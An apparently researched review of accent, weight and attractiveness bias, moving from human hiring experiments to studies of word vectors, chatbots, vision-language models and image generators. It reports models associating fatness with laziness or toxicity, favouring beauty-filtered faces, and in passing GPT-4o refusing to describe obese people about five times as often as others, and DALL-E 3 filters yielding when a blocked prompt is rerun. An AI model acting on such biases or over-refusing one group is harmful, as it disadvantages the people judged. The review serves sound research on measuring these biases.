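Wallace Lambert and colleagues published the first matched guise experiment in Montreal in 1960. They recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in French and in English, then played the recordings to English-speaking and French-speaking students as if each came from a different person. The students rated every voice on traits such as intelligence, kindness and height. Because the speaker and the content were the same in both recordings, any difference in the ratings had to come from the language.

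English-speaking students rated the English versions higher on most traits. French-speaking students also preferred the English versions, and they rated the French ones lower than the English-speaking students had, which suggests that people can share a stigma against their own group. Lambert's group soon applied the method to accents within English. Researchers now use the name for any test that presents the same content in two accents or dialects and compares how people judge the speaker or writer.

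*Accent Bias in Britain* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), a project at Queen Mary University of London and the University of York, is the largest recent study of British accents. The researchers first asked 827 people to rate 38 accents for prestige and pleasantness, given only the accents' names. The Birmingham accent ranked last for prestige, and the Afro-Caribbean, Indian, Liverpool and Cockney accents were also in the bottom ten.

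Next, 1,062 people listened to 20-second answers from mock interviews for a job in a law firm. Ten young men recorded the answers, two for each of five accents, all in formal English with standard grammar. The gaps between accents were much smaller than when people rated the accents by name alone. Listeners over 40 gave lower ratings to two working-class accents from the south-east, Estuary English and Multicultural London English, but younger listeners made no significant distinction. An earlier survey had found the same age pattern, so it's probable that the bias is not dying out and that people take on the established view as they get older.

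The third study tested 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters. The researchers wrote a good and a slightly poorer answer to each question and had speakers of every accent record both, which made 200 recordings, according to Accent Bias in Britain's *Attitudes at work*. Accent did not affect the listeners' ability to tell good answers from poor ones, and the lawyers' ratings closely matched those of other lawyers who had only read the answers.

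Levon and colleagues credit professionalism and diversity training at top law firms for this. They point out that the lowest individual ratings for good answers went to the same two south-eastern accents, and they don't claim the lawyers had no bias. The task also covered only the content of an answer, so an interviewer might show no bias on it and still prefer to hire someone who sounds like a colleague.

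Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) describes a meta-analysis, led by Niklas Schulte, of 22 studies with 3,615 participants. Participants rated applicants with a regional or foreign accent or dialect as less competent and less hireable, even when their answers were identical to those of other applicants. Listeners who spoke a non-standard variety were no more lenient. The meta-analysis also found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other people, so the results from sixty-one lawyers at elite firms are weak grounds for optimism about recruiters in general.

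*A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) provides the best single figure, combining 41 effects from 7,596 people. Interviewees with a standard accent had an advantage of d = 0.46, so one of them would outscore someone with a non-standard accent about 63% of the time. The bias was stronger against women. In an Australian study described by the Australian National University, a non-Anglo accent lowered ratings only for women's voices.

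### Prejudice or difficulty in understanding?

An employer could argue that accent differs from looks because it can make a person hard to understand. US law accepts this reason when the job depends on communication. If this difficulty explained most of the penalty for having an accent, it would be a mistake to call that penalty stigma.

Maindidze and colleagues found that the size of the penalty did not differ significantly with how easily listeners could understand the interviewees or how much speaking the job required. How far interviewers held the stereotype that people with such accents are less competent strongly predicted the penalty. A stereotype of coldness also predicted it, but less well. Spence, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who led another meta-analysis of accent and hiring in 2022, likewise concluded that broader prejudices influence these decisions.

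Older experiments also support the idea that bias against a language or accent doesn't depend on finding it hard to follow. Lambert's French-speaking students marked down the French recordings, and they can't have done so because they struggled to understand French. British adults rated the Birmingham accent last without hearing any recordings, so they weren't reacting to a speaker they found hard to follow.

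Intelligibility can still matter. Experimenters tend to use short, clear recordings, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none. A caller on a bad phone line may have trouble understanding an unfamiliar accent. But in the kind of interview researchers have studied, most of the penalty looks like prejudice.

### How the three compare

Bias about weight, looks and accent can't be reliably ranked by effect size. The hiring experiments give d = 0.46 for accent and d = 0.37 for looks, a difference too small to rank them given how much the experiments differ. The d of 1.14 for weight comes from the IAT, which measures how far the average person is from neutral on a sorting task, not how much worse an applicant does. The evidence on actual hiring is less consistent for weight than for the other two.

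Of the three biases, accent bias has changed least. *50 years of British accent bias*, by Sharma, Levon and Ye, compared its ratings with surveys from 1970 and the mid-2000s and found a "remarkably stable" hierarchy. Stated weight bias fell until about 2021 and then began to rise, while implicit weight bias did not change. Reports of experiencing weight stigma have risen much more. *Assessing Weight Stigma Interventions*, by Wang, Murley and colleagues (2025), cites estimates that 12% of people reported weight stigma in 2004–2006 and 40% in 2021, although differences between surveys could explain part of the increase. For looks, Hosoda and colleagues found smaller effects in more recent experiments, but their data stop in the early 2000s, and the beauty filter study shows that the halo effect persists.

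How openly people express a bias may matter most for AI, because a language model learns from what people are willing to write down. People are especially open about weight bias. Averaged over 2007 to 2024, stated preference for thin people had a d of 0.72, the largest of the seven topics that Charlesworth and colleagues studied. Disability was next at 0.41, and race was at 0.12. But stated and implicit weight bias correlate at only 0.20, so much of the bias doesn't show up in what people say about themselves.

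People are also fairly open about judging accents. In a 2006 survey by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a British association for human resources staff, 76% of employers admitted to discriminating by accent. Queen Mary University of London notes that people who know they shouldn't discriminate by ethnicity or gender may still "openly disparage" an accent. But among the older British listeners, only those who cared little about seeming prejudiced marked down the south-eastern accents.

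There is no comparable survey for looks, and people may not know that they have the bias, because calling a handsome candidate bright and capable doesn't feel like an insult to anybody else. If so, written text should contain many direct statements that fat people are lazy, some that a Birmingham accent sounds stupid, but few that plain people are less intelligent. A model would have to learn the bias about looks from patterns, such as which faces people describe in flattering words. Raters can also notice and mark down direct insults most easily, so the stigma that appears most often in the text may not be the one that remains strongest after training.

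## Body weight in language and image models

Studies published up to 2024 found links between fatness and bad qualities in newspaper text, some chatbots, and what models wrote about pictures of people. Work from 2025 found similar links in an image generator. There is much weaker evidence that models treat heavy people worse when making decisions.

### Word vectors trained on the news

Before chatbots became common, researchers often studied what a program learns from text by examining word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents how people use a word. The program word2vec learns these lists by predicting missing words. Given "obesity is ... for health", for example, it predicts the missing word and then adjusts its numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Words that appear in similar sentences end up with similar numbers.

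Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, trained word2vec on 103,581 New York Times articles published between 1980 and 2016. Every article contained at least one word such as "obese", "diet" or "fitness". They wanted to see how the model would position words for fatness in relation to gender, morality, health and social class.

Their vectors had 500 numbers per word, but the method also works with two. Suppose "woman" is (3, 4), "man" is (3, 0) and "obese" is (4, 3). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 4), a direction from masculine to feminine. The first number cancels out because both words share it, and it may reflect that both refer to adult humans.

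Cosine similarity scores "obese" on that direction by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors, adding the results and dividing by both vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for "obese" and 4 for the direction. The score is therefore (4 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Scores run from −1 (as masculine as possible) to 1 (as feminine as possible). If "burly" were (4, −3), it would score −0.6.

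A single pair of words gives a noisy direction, because "woman" and "man" differ in more than gender. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster instead took the difference between the average of many feminine words and the average of many masculine ones. They built the other three directions in the same way, from words for purity and impurity, health and illness, and wealth and poverty, and excluded words about body size from all of them. When they tested the directions on new words, between 92% and 98% fell on the expected side. They also retrained the model 25 times, each time on a random 90% of the articles, and counted a finding as robust only if it appeared in all 25 versions.

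The model associated "obese" and "overweight" with being feminine, immoral, unhealthy and low-class, and "slender" and "slim" with being moral and high-class. But "skinny" and "thin" leaned towards immoral, and "skinny" also leaned towards unhealthy, so the model had not simply learned that thinner is better. The words closest to "physically fit" included some that do not describe the body, such as "disciplined", "competent" and "personable".

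The newspaper mostly used "fat" for the nutrient, and the word's closest neighbours were terms such as "carb" and "saturated fat", so the researchers learned little from it. The results depend on the more clinical words "obese" and "overweight". A model can therefore learn to connect fatness with bad things even from a newspaper that rarely calls anybody fat.

These associations may not all reflect stigma, since an accurate report that obesity raises the risk of diabetes also puts "obese" near words for illness. The gender result is ambiguous too, because "exercise", "diet" and "healthy" were also feminine, which suggests that the newspaper mostly discussed bodies in connection with women. Most of the weight and health words, including "diet", also leaned towards low class.

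The link with immorality looks more like stigma, but the morality and health directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.55. A word that scored −0.3 on health and had no moral meaning of its own would therefore still score about −0.17 on morality. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster read the overlap as a sign that people treat health as a moral matter, which is plausible. Even so, some of the apparent immorality of "obese" could come from its link with illness.

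They found the same general pattern in a published model trained on Google News, so it isn't limited to one newspaper. They also made an early version of the argument that work on removing bias leaves a gap, pointing out that many methods focused on legally protected traits.

### Turning the association test into a prompt

Outsiders usually can't inspect the numbers inside a commercial chatbot, and asking it directly about a stereotype doesn't reveal much. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that couldn't be answered from the information provided, such as which of two people had behaved badly. GPT-4 correctly declined to pick anyone on 97.5% of the questions about physical appearance, compared with 99.9% for race and 93.7% for age, so weight and looks did not stand out from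 the protected classes on this test.

Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, replacing its timed key presses with a word-sorting task. The model receives a shuffled list of good and bad words and must write either "fat" or "thin" after each one. They score the answer like this, where N(fat, bad) is the number of bad words that the model paired with "fat":

bias = N(fat, bad) / [N(fat, bad) + N(fat, good)] + N(thin, good) / [N(thin, bad) + N(thin, good)] − 1

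A model scores 1 if it assigns every bad word to "fat" and every good word to "thin", −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it splits the words evenly.

Bai and colleagues print a sample answer for weight, in which the model wrote "fat" or "thin" after each of eight good words and eight bad ones. It wrote "thin" after all eight bad words, including "ugly" and "torture", and after two of the good words. It wrote "fat" after the other six good words. The score is 0/6 + 2/10 − 1 = −0.8, a strong association in favour of fat people.

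That answer was not typical, but the results for weight were mixed. Bai and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2024 with four versions of the prompt. The last version replaced the good and bad words with synonyms.

| Model | Main version | Second wording | Third wording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
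| Claude 3 Opus | −0.27 | −0.48 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| All eight | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The average association between fatness and negative words was very weak. Only GPT-4 showed a fairly clear association under every wording, but its result was unstable, because it had scored almost exactly 1 in a pilot a few months earlier.

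Protected classes did worse on the main version of the test, with average scores of 0.63 for disability, 0.42 for age and 0.71 for race. Taken at face value, this counts against the gap answer, which predicts that bias should persist most for traits that discrimination law does not cover.

But comparing scores across traits is risky, because the scores seem to depend as much on the words used for the groups as on the groups themselves. In the race test, models chose between the words "black" and "white", and writers use "black" for grim things that have nothing to do with people. When Bai and colleagues used typically Black and white names instead, the average score was about zero. Models may similarly pair "disabled" with negative words partly because of how it sounds next to "abled".

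The most surprising model was Claude 3 Opus, which favoured "fat" under all four wordings, too consistently to be noise. The tests on sexual orientation also slightly favoured gay people on average. One possible explanation is that training a model not to insult a group can overshoot, so that it gives the bad words to the other group when it has to choose. If so, the training of Claude 3 Opus did affect how it treats weight, though not necessarily by carry-over.

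The forced choice is also a weakness of the test, because a model can't answer that neither word fits. A high score may show only that the model can recognise the stereotype. Bai and colleagues accept this and say they wouldn't necessarily want a model to score zero, since such a model might be unable to recognise stereotypes at all. They propose using the test to find areas that deserve a closer look.

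### What models write about a picture of a fat person

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a person's body in a picture changes what a multimodal model writes about them.

Howard and colleagues used 171,000 computer-generated images, arranged in sets. The images in a set show the same scene and occupation, and differ only in the person's race, gender or a physical characteristic such as obesity. Real photographs of a fat doctor and a thin doctor would also differ in lighting, clothes and background. The researchers gave the images to five open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o with identical instructions, for example to list five keywords that describe the person's characteristics, and collected more than 57 million responses.

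Because there were so many responses, the researchers scored them automatically with Perspective, a program that rates text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. They then took the difference between the highest and lowest score in each set. If a model's answer about a thin nurse scored 0.05 and its answer about a fat nurse in the same ward scored 0.45, the difference would be 0.40.

The differences were usually small. In the tenth of cases where they were largest, however, pictures of obese people drew the most toxic answer 60% to 80% of the time. In the sets that varied race and gender, pictures of Black people did so 40% to 50% of the time. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the sets contain different groups, but Howard and colleagues describe the disparity by body type as greater.

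The program that scores toxicity may rate an answer as more toxic just because it uses the word "fat", which many people use as an insult, even when the description is correct. The character judgments are better evidence, because nobody can see from a picture of a person at work that they are selfish. *Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) quotes several of the judgments that Howard's team reported for fat people, including "lazy", "unmotivated", "rude" and "selfish".

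The weight result is also limited because it depends on artificial pictures. Howard and colleagues tested the models on real photographs too, but those had labels only for gender, ethnicity and age. An image generator asked for an obese person may draw an extreme or unflattering body, and a model might respond less harshly to an ordinary photograph of a heavy person.

The study is good evidence that open multimodal models from 2024 sometimes insulted fat people without being prompted about weight. It also shows why a small test could miss this. If a model writes something vicious about one in every few hundred fat people, an auditor who tries fifty pictures will probably see nothing wrong, but a service with millions of users would produce such answers every day.

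### Who image generators draw as lazy or greedy

In 2025 Warren and colleagues gave an image model a character trait and looked at the body it drew, rather than showing a model a fat person and asking about character. They prompted DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, with "photo of a person who is" followed by one of forty words. The words formed twenty pairs, such as "lazy" and "diligent", which the researchers took mostly from scholarship on moral stereotypes about weight. They generated 100 images for each word, 4,000 in all.

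Four people used a chart of drawn figures to rate the body size of everyone in the images from 1 (extremely thin) to 10 (extremely fat). The researchers averaged the four ratings and treated roughly 1 to 2 as underweight, 3 to 5 as normal, 6 to 7 as overweight and 8 to 10 as obese.

People in the negative images averaged 3.80, and people in the positive images averaged 3.26. The table shows the pairs with the largest differences, followed by those with no effect or a reversed one.

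| Negative / positive word | Average size, negative | Average size, positive | Overweight or obese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| gluttonous / moderate | 6.60 | 3.31 | at least 43% |
| immoderate / austere | 4.91 | 3.20 | 23% |
| greedy / charitable | 4.54 | 2.94 | 12% |
| lazy / diligent | 4.58 | 3.17 | 18% |
| inept / competent | 3.88 | 3.13 | 1% |
| unintelligent / intelligent | 3.58 | 3.10 | 0% |
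| unhealthy / healthy | 3.38 | 3.22 | 14% |
| weak-willed / strong-willed | 3.58 | 3.60 | 1% |
| disgusting / clean | 3.31 | 3.39 | 0% |
| gross / refined | 3.09 | 3.18 | 2% |
| ungodly / godly | 3.18 | 3.35 | 0% |
| poor / wealthy | 2.47 | 3.31 | 0% |

In the other eight pairs, such as "sloppy" and "put-together" or "sinful" and "virtuous", the negative word produced slightly heavier people, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Altogether, the negative word produced significantly heavier people in fourteen pairs and significantly thinner people in two ("poor" and "ungodly"). The four pairs containing "unhealthy", "weak-willed", "disgusting" and "gross" showed no significant difference.

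The effect is concentrated in four of the twenty word pairs. Across the other sixteen, the average difference was only about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale. "Gluttonous" is also weak evidence of stigma, because the word means eating too much, and a generator that draws a gluttonous person as fat may only be illustrating the definition. The same applies, less strongly, to "immoderate."

The results for "lazy" and "greedy" matter most, since neither word mentions food or bodies. Eighteen per cent of the lazy people were fat, and Warren and colleagues describe them as typically lying on couches and overeating. None of the diligent people were fat. Laziness is among the most common stereotypes about fat people, so this result makes sense. It is odder that "weak-willed" and "disgusting" showed no link to fatness, because people who dislike fatness often describe fat people in those terms.

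One model's associations don't predict another's, as the results for "poor" show. The New York Times vectors associated fatness with low social class, but DALL-E 3 drew 87% of poor people as underweight and none as fat. Perhaps captioned photographs of poverty more often show hunger abroad, while American newspapers write about obesity in poor neighbourhoods. DALL-E 3 drew 54% of "unhealthy" people as underweight and 14% as overweight or obese, so the average for "unhealthy" hardly differed from that for "healthy".

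Safety filters did not prevent any of this. Words such as "lazy", "disgusting" and "gross" sometimes caused the system to block a request with an error message, but running the same request again always worked.

### Fat people missing from ordinary pictures

None of the 2,023 people in Warren's positive images was overweight or obese. Overweight or obese people made up 3.4% of the whole collection, so there would have been about 69 in the positive images if they had been equally common there. In the United States, around 73% of adults are overweight or obese. The generator also drew far too many underweight people, at 24% compared with 1.6% of American adults.

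Warren and colleagues call this an erasure of fat bodies and argue that it could increase stigma, as they say it does in the mass media. But the study can't show that positive words make DALL-E 3 leave out fat people, because it had no neutral prompt such as "photo of a person". The model might draw almost everybody thin unless the prompt includes a word like "lazy", and even "bad" produced no fat people.

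Other image generators also show few heavy people. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, used Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney to make 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 different diseases. Two raters judged each picture. Between 3% and 5% of the patients were overweight, depending on the generator, compared with 32% of the general population.

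The true gap may be even wider than it looks, because obesity was one of the 29 diseases. Pictures of obesity patients made up about 3.5% of the collection. If nearly all of those patients looked overweight, they would make up most of the overweight people in the study, and patients with the other 28 diseases would almost all be slim. But the images didn't show whole bodies, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that judging weight from a face is difficult.

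In the pictures of stigmatised diseases, Bing and Meta drew women as heavier than men, but Midjourney drew them as lighter. So the link between fatness and femininity in the newspaper vectors doesn't carry over reliably to pictures.

The absence of fat people from generated images isn't necessarily stigma on its own. A generator trained on advertisements and stock photographs will draw slim people because those pictures show slim people, which requires no judgment about fatness. The absence can still do harm. For example, a medical school that illustrates its slides with these images would teach students to expect thin patients. Together with the results for "lazy" and "greedy", the absence also means that fat people are rare in these pictures unless the prompt is unflattering.

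### Do the associations affect decisions?

A model could connect fatness with laziness and still treat a fat applicant fairly. To test this, Bai and colleagues gave the models a decision task for each of their 21 stereotypes. For weight, the model wrote short profiles of two actresses, one fat and one thin. It then recommended one to audition for a film with a pleasant theme and the other for a film with an unpleasant theme. The score is the share of answers that recommended the fat actress for the film with the unpleasant theme, so 0.5 means no bias.

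The average for weight was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.53), and three variations of the task gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.45. Of the 21 topics, only weight and Buddhism showed no significant bias. Claude 3 Opus and the two smaller Llama models refused the main version of the task altogether.

GPT-4 assigned the fat actress to the unpleasant film only 22% of the time, even though it had the strongest association between "fat" and bad words. Bai and colleagues argue that their association test helps predict decisions. Across all topics, GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 for each one-point increase in its association score. If the odds were even at first, that would raise the chance of a biased decision from 50% to 73%. For weight, however, its decisions went against its association, so a high association score does not reliably predict how a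 model will treat fat people.

The decision result is only partly reassuring, because the film task doesn't involve much disadvantage, and an actress may well prefer the tragedy. For ethnicity, Bai and colleagues used a hiring task with one higher-status and one lower-status job, and the models recommended minority applicants for the lower-status job in roughly three quarters of cases. The film task doesn't show how the same models would have treated a fat applicant and a thin one in that hiring task.

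AI hiring tools may also be more biased when they compare applicants than when they judge them one at a time. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when Bai and colleagues had it judge one profile at a time instead of comparing two. The human hiring experiments on weight showed a similar difference. People who chose between two candidates favoured the slim one, but recruiters who saw a single profile showed no such preference. If this holds for weight in AI systems too, software that ranks applicants against each other would carry more risk of weight bias than software that scores each one separately.

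Howard and colleagues found one difference in treatment that doesn't depend on a made-up scenario. GPT-4o wrote less toxic text than the open models, but it refused to describe the characteristics of obese people 4% to 6% of the time, about five times as often as for other groups. The researchers suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic answers after the model generated them. Such a filter would protect people from insults, but the product would also work less often for fat people who uploaded their own pictures.

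The best recent evidence on decisions is still *Artificial Intolerance*, the 2026 study of stigmatising language in medical notes. It suggests that a current model could give a heavy patient worse advice when the doctor's notes are contemptuous, but it doesn't show whether the same would happen with neutral notes. Warren's and Wiegand's studies tested pictures, so they don't show this either.

For weight, the evidence of biased associations is stronger than the evidence of unequal decisions, but even the associations were found mostly in older systems. The chatbots Bai tested date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023. These results give researchers a reason to test current models for weight bias, but they don't reliably show how much bias those models have.

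## Facial attractiveness in models that see and draw people

Multimodal models rate people's character more favorably when a beauty filter has altered their faces. Similarly, when a user asks an image generator for a trustworthy or intelligent person, it tends to draw a face like the ones it draws for "attractive". These results are more consistent than those on weight, but they concern first impressions and don't show whether a model would favor the better-looking candidate in hiring.

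### The beauty-filter test

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) reused the images from the human experiment with the beauty filter, which show 462 people with and without it. Everyone wears the same clothes and has a neutral expression, and the background is plain. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

The researchers showed the images one at a time to seven open models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5, and asked 91 questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 39 offered a choice between two jobs, 41 were about character and interests, and 11 were about circumstances such as wealth. A typical question asked whether the person was confident or insecure.

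To cancel out any preference for the first answer, the researchers asked each question in four versions, swapping the two answers and the letters in the instruction to reply with "(a) or (b)". They ran each version three times, which gave twelve answers per image for every question and about seven million answers in all. An image's score is the share of its twelve answers that matched a given option. If a model answered "confident" six times for someone's original photograph and nine times for the filtered one, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.75.

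On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference to 83.8% of the questions, ranging from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This average is calculated from the results for the individual models; the paper's abstract gives 86.2%.

Thirty-three of the questions paired a good trait with a bad one, so they test for the halo effect. The filter significantly changed the answers in 92.6% of the 231 combinations of model and question (94.8% in the abstract). In four of those combinations it made the good trait less likely, so the halo effect appeared in about 91%.

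### How large the halo effect is

These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a test with 462 images on each side can detect tiny differences. Phi 3.5 chose "accepting" over "racist" 99% of the time for the original faces and 100% for the filtered ones. That counts as a halo effect, and so does Gemma 3's choice of "professional" over "amateur" 10% of the time for the original faces and 54% for the filtered ones.

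The table shows how often the seven models chose the good trait, on average. The last column gives the smallest and largest changes among individual models, in percentage points.

| Good / bad trait | Original face | Filtered face | Change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident / insecure | 45% | 80% | +35 | +27 to +47 |
| professional / amateur | 35% | 65% | +30 | +10 to +50 |
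| outgoing / shy | 19% | 40% | +21 | +14 to +30 |
| happy / sad | 13% | 34% | +21 | +5 to +29 |
| trustworthy / untrustworthy | 63% | 79% | +16 | +8 to +31 |
| ambitious / lazy | 67% | 82% | +15 | +10 to +21 |
| honest / sleazy | 77% | 81% | +4 | −2 to +11 |
| obedient / unruly | 61% | 61% | 0 | −4 to +4 |

Across all 33 pairs, the filter made the models choose the good trait 16 percentage points more often. This effect is large for a filter that leaves the person, clothes and expression the same.

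The pattern also seems fairly similar to the one in human judgments. Attractiveness mattered a lot for social traits such as "confident" and "outgoing" and little for "honest", as in Eagly's 1991 review. Trustworthiness was the exception, as it was when people rated the same images.

The study doesn't really test whether models associate attractiveness with intelligence. The abstract gives intelligence as an example of the halo effect, but the study paired "intelligent" with "possessive" and treated the pair as a gender stereotype, so that pair isn't among the 33.

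### Looks compared with sex, age and race

The same models were also biased on protected traits. A person's sex significantly affected the answers to 76% of the 91 questions, age 69% and race 62%. Attractiveness affected the answers to more questions than any of these traits, but the effects of sex could be just as large. On average, the models chose "doctor" over "nurse" 63% of the time for men and 37% for women. They chose "bus driver" over "aircraft pilot" 50% of the time for Black faces and 40% for White ones.

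This supports only half of the gap answer. The models had learned a stigma about looks, but there is no sign that their developers had removed stereotypes about protected groups while leaving that stigma in place. Sex and race are on every legal list of protected traits, yet gender differences appeared in 93% of the tests built on gender-stereotyped jobs, and racial differences in 36% of the tests built on race-stereotyped jobs. Legal protection doesn't seem to predict how much bias remains in these models.

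The filter affected answers about women more than answers about men in all seven models, and in five it widened the differences between the sexes. A hiring tool that behaved like this could penalise plain women more than plain men, which might give a rejected woman a sex discrimination claim even though the law doesn't mention looks.

### What else the filter might have changed

Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that beauty filters make people look younger, and the models' answers often depended on age. Some of the apparent preference for beauty may therefore be a preference for youth. The filter could also have made some women look more feminine, and the researchers didn't check whether it changed how clearly the models saw a face as male or female.

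A filtered photograph also looks more like professional work. This might explain part of the large effect on "professional" and "amateur", since those words could describe the picture as easily as the person.

The existing data could help separate these explanations, because at least 25 people rated the attractiveness of every image, including the unfiltered ones. If the models also gave better answers about people rated more attractive in the unfiltered images, compared with others of the same age and sex, neither the filter's effect on age nor its smooth finish could be the reason.

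Another limit is that all seven models are small by current standards, with between 4 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The licences for the photographs forbid sending them to models that run on a company's servers, which ruled out GPT-4 and similar products. GPT-4 also often refused to answer when the image showed a single face.

The models in the study had no way to answer that a photograph can't reveal whether somebody is honest, and they had only the face to go on. An employer's software would normally also have a CV, and the face might matter much less next to ten years of relevant experience. For the questions about jobs, the models had to guess a person's occupation, which is different from deciding whether to employ them.

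### Faces drawn from a character trait

Doh and colleagues prompted image generators with a trait and examined the resulting faces, much as Warren's team did with body size. They used two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, to generate front-facing photos of Asian, Black and White men and women. The prompts described the person as attractive, happy, intelligent, sociable or trustworthy, or as the opposite of one of these. Other prompts named no trait. Each model generated 200 images per prompt, for a total of 26,400 faces.

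The researchers then used two programs that do for images what word vectors do for words, giving similar images similar numbers. For each trait, they calculated

L = average distance from the "unattractive" faces − average distance from the "attractive" faces

The score L compares faces only within the same race and sex. If the "intelligent" Black women were on average 0.9 away from the "unattractive" Black women and 0.7 away from the "attractive" ones, L would be 0.2. A positive score means the faces look more like the "attractive" ones.

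In both versions of Stable Diffusion, good traits generally scored above zero and bad traits below it. Every result was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men. But the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest. Comparing 200 faces with 200 others gives 40,000 distances, which are not independent because each face appears in 200 of them.

The result for White faces is also less certain than it appears. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared the average position of each group of faces instead of every pair. It found a clear halo effect for Asian and Black women, but White women with good traits were closer to the unattractive faces. The 2026 study measured distance differently and found the usual pattern for White women in the same version of the generator.

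Nobody checked whether people would find the "attractive" faces attractive, so the word here means whatever Stable Diffusion draws when a prompt contains it. According to the 2025 paper, "unattractive" women in generated images tend to look older and have neutral or downturned expressions, and the faces for most of the bad traits share these features. The generator may have one way of drawing an unfavourable face, which it uses for "unintelligent" and "untrustworthy" as well as "unattractive". That would still be a harmful association, but it would involve age, mood and grooming as much as beauty.

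When the prompt named no trait, version 2.1 drew faces that were closer to the unattractive ones by default. In version 3.5, the women were closer to the attractive faces, but on one of the two programs the men were still closer to the unattractive ones. So someone who asks the newer version for a picture of a woman tends to get an attractive one, even if the prompt doesn't mention looks.

How the developers chose the training images may have contributed. According to the available documentation, they used programs that rank pictures by how pleasing they look, and such a ranking could easily favour pictures of good-looking people. Human raters and reward models could push generators in the same direction during preference training.

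### Women whom software takes for men

Doh and colleagues also ran the generated faces through three programs that classify a face as male or female. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the sex in the prompt.

Two of the programs did much worse on women generated with a negative trait. In images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, InsightFace correctly classified 85% of the "happy" women and 29% of the "unhappy" ones, while DeepFace correctly classified 69% and 11%. Facial expression can't easily explain all of this, because there was a similar gap for intelligence: InsightFace correctly classified 76% of the "intelligent" women and 33% of the "unintelligent" ones. The lowest figure was for "unhappy" Black women from Stable Diffusion 3.5, whom InsightFace classified correctly 1% of the time. Accuracy was much higher for men, and DeepFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of them whatever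 the trait.

The third program, FairFace, recognised 91% of the "unhappy" women from version 2.1 as women, so most of the faces must have contained enough information to classify them that way. The generator may have drawn some of these women as men, in which case the other programs classified those images correctly, but this is unlikely to be the general explanation. The 2025 paper suggests that the other programs rely on signs such as make-up, which the generator tends to leave out when it draws a woman with a bad trait.

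FairFace's developers trained it on faces balanced by race, which is a protected class, and it also made far fewer mistakes than the other two programs on faces with unflattering traits. This is what we would expect if the carry-over answer is right, but it's weak evidence because the three programs differ in many other ways.

### Emotions in newer image generators

Image generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1 also associate bad moods with plainer faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025, four Western and four Chinese. They collected 56,000 faces by asking for portraits of a person who was happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful, or of a person with no emotion specified. A group of classifiers trained on human ratings then sorted the faces into low, medium and high attractiveness.

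When the prompt named no emotion, 3.4% of the faces the generators made fell into the low-attractiveness group. The share rose to 17% for angry people, 21% for sad people, 27% for fearful people and 46% for disgusted people. Adding "happy" hardly changed the share, and slightly fewer happy faces than neutral ones counted as highly attractive.

The expressions themselves could explain part of this. A wrinkled nose and a twisted mouth make most people less attractive for a moment, and all the classifiers were trained on the beauty-filter photographs, where everyone has a neutral expression. The result for "surprised" supports this explanation, because surprise is neither good nor bad, but it raised the share of unattractive faces to 20%, about as much as sadness did.

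Age accounts for another part. Adding "angry" to the prompt raised the share of faces aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%, and the classifiers rated middle-aged faces lower even when the prompt named no emotion. Anger raised the share of unattractive faces by 13.9 percentage points overall, but by only 8.5 among young faces and 2.6 among middle-aged ones. Much of the overall rise therefore happened because the generators drew older people. Age is a protected class, so checking the ages of the people in these pictures would catch some of what looks like a bias about beauty.

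### Commercial models overrate people's looks

The beauty-filter study couldn't include commercial models, but Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*. They asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate photographs of 102 people from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). A group of 2,513 people had already rated the same photographs on the same scale. The researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice and so has a commercial interest in how well general chatbots rate faces.

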